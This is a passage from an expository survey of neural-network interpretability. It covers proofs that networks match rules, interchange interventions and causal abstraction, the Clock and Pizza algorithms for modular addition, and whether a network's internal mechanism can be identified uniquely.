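Rearranging the network's contributions before making such worst-case assumptions can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 if y = 1 and 0 if y = 2, while another contributes 0 if y = 1 and 10 if y = 2. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it uses two different values of y at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part into the other before taking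 the worst cases. Without this step, their guarantee would be 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

The main obstacle is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, each simplification was nearly correct, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. The actual errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof can use this only if someone can explain why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

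In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) apply the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program uses an explanation of how a network works to build an idealised version of it. For each pair of inputs, the program calculates the correct answer's lead over the others in the idealised network, and how far the real network can deviate from the idealised one. If the lead is too large for the deviation to overturn, the real network must give the correct answer for that pair.

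A wrong explanation can only weaken the guarantee here, not make it false, so the strength of the guarantee also tests the explanation. Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it would take to run all inputs. Explanations from two earlier papers on the same task yielded no useful guarantee.

Another option is to still require agreement, but only on some inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches vision models for circuits, meaning parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and proves that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. The circuit is still a network, but there is less of it to translate into a rule.

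All the accuracy guarantees above needed an explanation that people had worked out by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's internal values at many layers in terms of one shared set of features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. If the crosscoder's description is off by at most ε at one layer, then at the next layer it is off by at most

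K·ε + (new error)

where K limits how much the layer can magnify differences. If K were 2 at each of ten layers, an error at the start could grow 1,024-fold.

The new error comes partly from features that affect the same unit. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each unit. In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing model, these strongest features account for just 30% of the features' total contribution. Training the crosscoder differently raised this share to 80% but made the reconstruction error 20% larger. The method gives meaningful bounds for single feedforward layers, but the errors for the full model are still too large for it to guarantee anything.

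## The same outputs from different internal computations

A proof that a network equals a rule determines all of the network's outputs, but not the steps that lead to them. For example, Hara and Watanabe proved that a path-finding network equals its target rule, although the formula the network learned splits long paths in a different place than the rule does. A program that followed the formula would compute different intermediate results from one that followed the rule.

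### Weak and strong equivalence

A computer can get the same answers in arithmetic as people without working them out the same way, so cognitive scientists faced this problem early. They call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, asks what evidence could establish strong equivalence. People who think aloud while solving a problem reveal some of their intermediate states. Reaction times show which problems take more work. Researchers have also reconstructed detailed steps of subtraction from children's mistakes.

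Strong equivalence also depends on which operations count as basic. Two programs that multiply the same numbers in the same order run the same algorithm if multiplication counts as a single step, but otherwise they may differ, because one of them might multiply by repeated addition. Pylyshyn thinks no simple method can settle which operations are basic in the human mind.

In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn describes a box that emits single and double electrical spikes. The double spike comes before the single one, except after a certain longer pattern. This rule predicts the box's output perfectly but explains almost nothing about the box. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If someone used the box to send German, the regularity would disappear, although nothing inside the box had changed.

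Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, doubted that rules could match even the outputs exactly. In the networks he had in mind, which model human intuition, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of many such patterns. Precise laws then hold only for the units, and a description in terms of concepts must be incomplete, informal or inexact. He compared such descriptions to classical mechanics, which approximates quantum mechanics.

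Later exact results limit this view but don't refute it. Hara and Watanabe's formulas use ordinary concepts like "father", but their networks are small and designed for such proofs. Exact translations of less restricted networks usually contain conditions on weighted sums, which are not concepts in Smolensky's sense.

Even the evidence about the human mind's intermediate states is disputed. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that reaction times and verbal reports cannot distinguish between computational models unless the models' states correspond to types of brain state. Researchers can read every internal value in an artificial network, so its algorithm might seem easy to identify.

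### Two networks for exclusive-or

Two small ReLU networks can compute exclusive-or in different ways. The sum network is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

and the difference network is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂

On inputs of 0 and 1, their outputs are identical:

| Inputs | Sum network: h₁, h₂ | Difference network: h₁, h₂ | Output of both |
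| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The sum network counts the 1s and makes a correction if there are two, which fits the rule "at least one, but not both". The difference network has a unit for each way the inputs can differ, which fits the rule "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁". The two rules are logically equivalent.

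The two networks can give different outputs when their inputs or hidden units are changed. If both inputs are 0.5, the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. If we delete h₂ from both networks and count any output above 0.5 as 1, the sum network computes OR and the difference network computes "x₁ and not x₂".

### The Clock and the Pizza

Training can also produce different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which gives the remainder of a + b after division by 59. In the networks they studied most closely, training had arranged the 59 numbers around circles. The calculation is easier to follow with 12 numbers, as on a clock face, where each number n sits at an angle of 30n degrees.

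The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. For 10 + 3 it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplying coordinates, which the attention mechanism can do.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°, and the midpoint of 5 and 8, which have the same sum, lies on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, so the answer is 1 again. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. The network can find the right slices using only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

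Both algorithms give each candidate answer c a score and choose the highest. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the Pizza gives 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 the same scores. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite the factor is only 0.027.

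Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles was always right. With one circle, only the Pizza network failed completely at certain differences between a and b. Like the children's mistakes in subtraction, these errors are evidence of which algorithm is being used.

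A good fit is weaker evidence. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it.

Small design choices determined which algorithm the networks learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously and found that networks learned the Pizza algorithm below a certain strength and the Clock algorithm above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks. The networks also learned other solutions, since only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

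*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In both, a group of units gives higher scores to answers at roughly equal intervals, for example about every fourth number. Groups with different intervals together single out one answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem recovers a number from its remainders. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the networks run the same algorithm if narrowing down the answer counts as a basic operation, but different algorithms if the basic operations are multiplication and absolute value.

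### Swapping internal values

The tests for the Clock and the Pizza work only for modular addition. Causal abstraction is a more general standard. A rule system is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's internal values into the rule system's variables so that changing a value in the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the rule system.

The usual test is the interchange intervention:

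1. Choose a variable in the rule system and the part of the network that supposedly holds it.
2. Run both systems on one input, the source, and record the values of the variable and of that part.
3. Run both on another input, the base, but replace these values with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The share of source and base pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

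Suppose h₂ in the sum network represents the variable "both inputs are 1". Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The rule "at least one, but not both" keeps "at least one" = true from the base and takes "both" = true from the source, so it predicts 0. The network keeps h₁ = 1 from the base, takes h₂ = 1 from the source and outputs 1 − 2 = −1. This is below 0.5, so the label is 0, as predicted.

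The four inputs make 16 pairs. If h₂ stands for the second part of each rule, the results are:

| Rule | Sum network | Difference network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one, but not both | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁ | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The swaps therefore distinguish two algorithms that no test of ordinary outputs could tell apart on this domain.

However, the sum network's perfect score measures only whether the labels match. Its raw output equals the rule's 0 or 1 in only ten of the 16 swaps. In the other six, the swap creates a combination of hidden values that no input produces, such as h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over a similar problem, in which Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the network works. One reply was that people can still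 use the resulting explanations to predict and control the network.

Testing every swap is rarely possible. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 inputs, so a single variable has about 12 million pairs to test. For text, the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Researchers therefore estimate the accuracy from random samples, and a perfect score, like perfect fidelity, does not rule out failures on untested cases. A claim about internal steps can be exact or approximate, just like a claim about outputs.

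For at least one trained network, an exact claim is possible on an infinite domain. Hara and Watanabe's network checks whether a person has a father, and a single number carries the result. Swapping this number between a person with a father and a person without one must swap the network's answers for them, in every family tree. However, the rule has only one step, so there is little mechanism to test.

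### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers often simplify a network before looking for a readable mechanism. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the type of the next closing bracket in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, nearly perfect on unseen patterns, and about 75% accurate at greater depths.

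One simplification reduced the vectors that control attention in the second layer to four dimensions. The simplified networks made almost exactly the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns but often differed on unseen ones, so a person who relied on them would have underestimated the originals. Another simplification made each position attend to a single other position. It matched the original closely except at greater depths, where it was slightly more accurate, so a person who relied on it would have overestimated the original.

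The reduction to four dimensions keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most on a sample of training data, but a direction with little variation can still matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only two dimensions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four dimensions.

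Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for some kinds of prediction than others, which suggests that the problem is worse when a model has to use one particular feature precisely, as in matching brackets.

### Many explanations for one network

Even without simplification, the usual tests may not single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or. With two hidden layers of three units, the network was small enough to search almost exhaustively, and they looked for explanations in two ways.

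Their first search began with the network. They listed every subnetwork, or circuit, that computes exclusive-or on its own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates that fit the units' activity, and found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The other search started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match intermediate values to groups of units with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had some of these matches.

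Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

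Part of this variety comes from a weak criterion. A circuit that computes exclusive-or in isolation is sufficient for the task, but the full network may not depend on it. If a network has two redundant circuits, the two explanations conflict only if each claims to be complete. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also justify leaving out the rest of the network. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

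They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an explanation helps people predict or control a network, it may not need to be the only one.

### Any algorithm on any network

In the exclusive-or examples, each variable had its own units. Larger networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers first transform the hidden values with a reversible function called an alignment map. They then swap some of the transformed values and reverse the transformation. They train the map so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map.

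Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the test can become uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for swaps between values that inputs can produce. The theorem requires the possible inputs to be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from each layer. The network must also have enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps.

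The conditions indicate how such a map can work. The hidden values identify the input, so the map itself can calculate the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can set the hidden values so that the later layers produce the predicted output. The map is then computing the algorithm, so finding the algorithm there is not evidence that the network runs it.

The difference network for exclusive-or doesn't meet these conditions. Its hidden values are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map from those values can determine whether both inputs are 1. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly lose no information about their inputs, assuming exact real arithmetic.

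Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with models that had random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a powerful map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy throughout training.

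Sutter and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps worked less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate comparisons become harder to access there. This pattern disappeared with non-linear maps. One algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every map. The researchers attribute this result to the limited capacity of their maps.

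Sutter and colleagues' theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting and do not claim that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. In their experiments, however, they trained maps that succeeded on separate test data, so good results on new inputs do not rule out an empty alignment.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but networks seem to encode some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. A better option may be to consider how complicated a map has to be. In the model with 410 million parameters, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, and linear maps came close to perfect only at the end. An interchange score would mean more if researchers also reported how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network. Researchers have used such controls before but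 have not agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

Huang and colleagues' 2026 method for turning transformers into programs starts from the model's own computation rather than a chosen algorithm, so no trained map can supply the algorithm. However, its readable programs only approximate the model.

### When the mechanism matters

An exact rule can be enough to predict a network's behaviour or certify that it is safe. Smolensky says that if a system has an exact description at one level, one can ignore the levels below it when predicting behaviour. Similarly, if a proof shows that a network gives the same outputs as a safe rule on every input it can receive, including the effects of rounding, an inspector does not need to know whether it works like the sum network or the difference network. Compact proofs use the mechanism, but only to shorten the calculation.

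This argument no longer works if the rule is approximate or the inputs may leave the domain. The two exclusive-or networks give opposite answers at (0.5, 0.5), and their shared rule covers only 0s and 1s, so it can't be used to predict either answer. Knowing the mechanism helps here if the description of it also holds for the new inputs, which was not true of the simplified bracket networks.

A rule can match a network's outputs exactly and still give the wrong reason for a decision. Rudin's objection that a surrogate may use different features from the model therefore applies to exact rules too. Suppose everyone in the domain has either both a degree and a licence or neither. A rule that requires a degree and a rule that requires a licence then always give the same answer. If a network uses only the licence, both rules can match its outputs, but only the licence rule gives the network's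 reason for rejecting an applicant.

Editing a network also requires knowing its mechanism. Deleting h₂ from the sum network turns exclusive-or into OR, but deleting either hidden unit from the difference network does not. Knowing only that a network computes exclusive-or is not enough to tell which weights to change. Retraining can change a network's behaviour without this knowledge, but the new function needs its own proof.

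Someone editing a network doesn't necessarily need a unique explanation of it. If several explanations correctly predict the effect of changing a certain value, any of them can be used to plan that change. They may still make different predictions about other changes, so an explanation that perfectly predicts the effects of swapping values between two inputs may be wrong about the effect of deleting a unit or setting it to a value it never normally takes.
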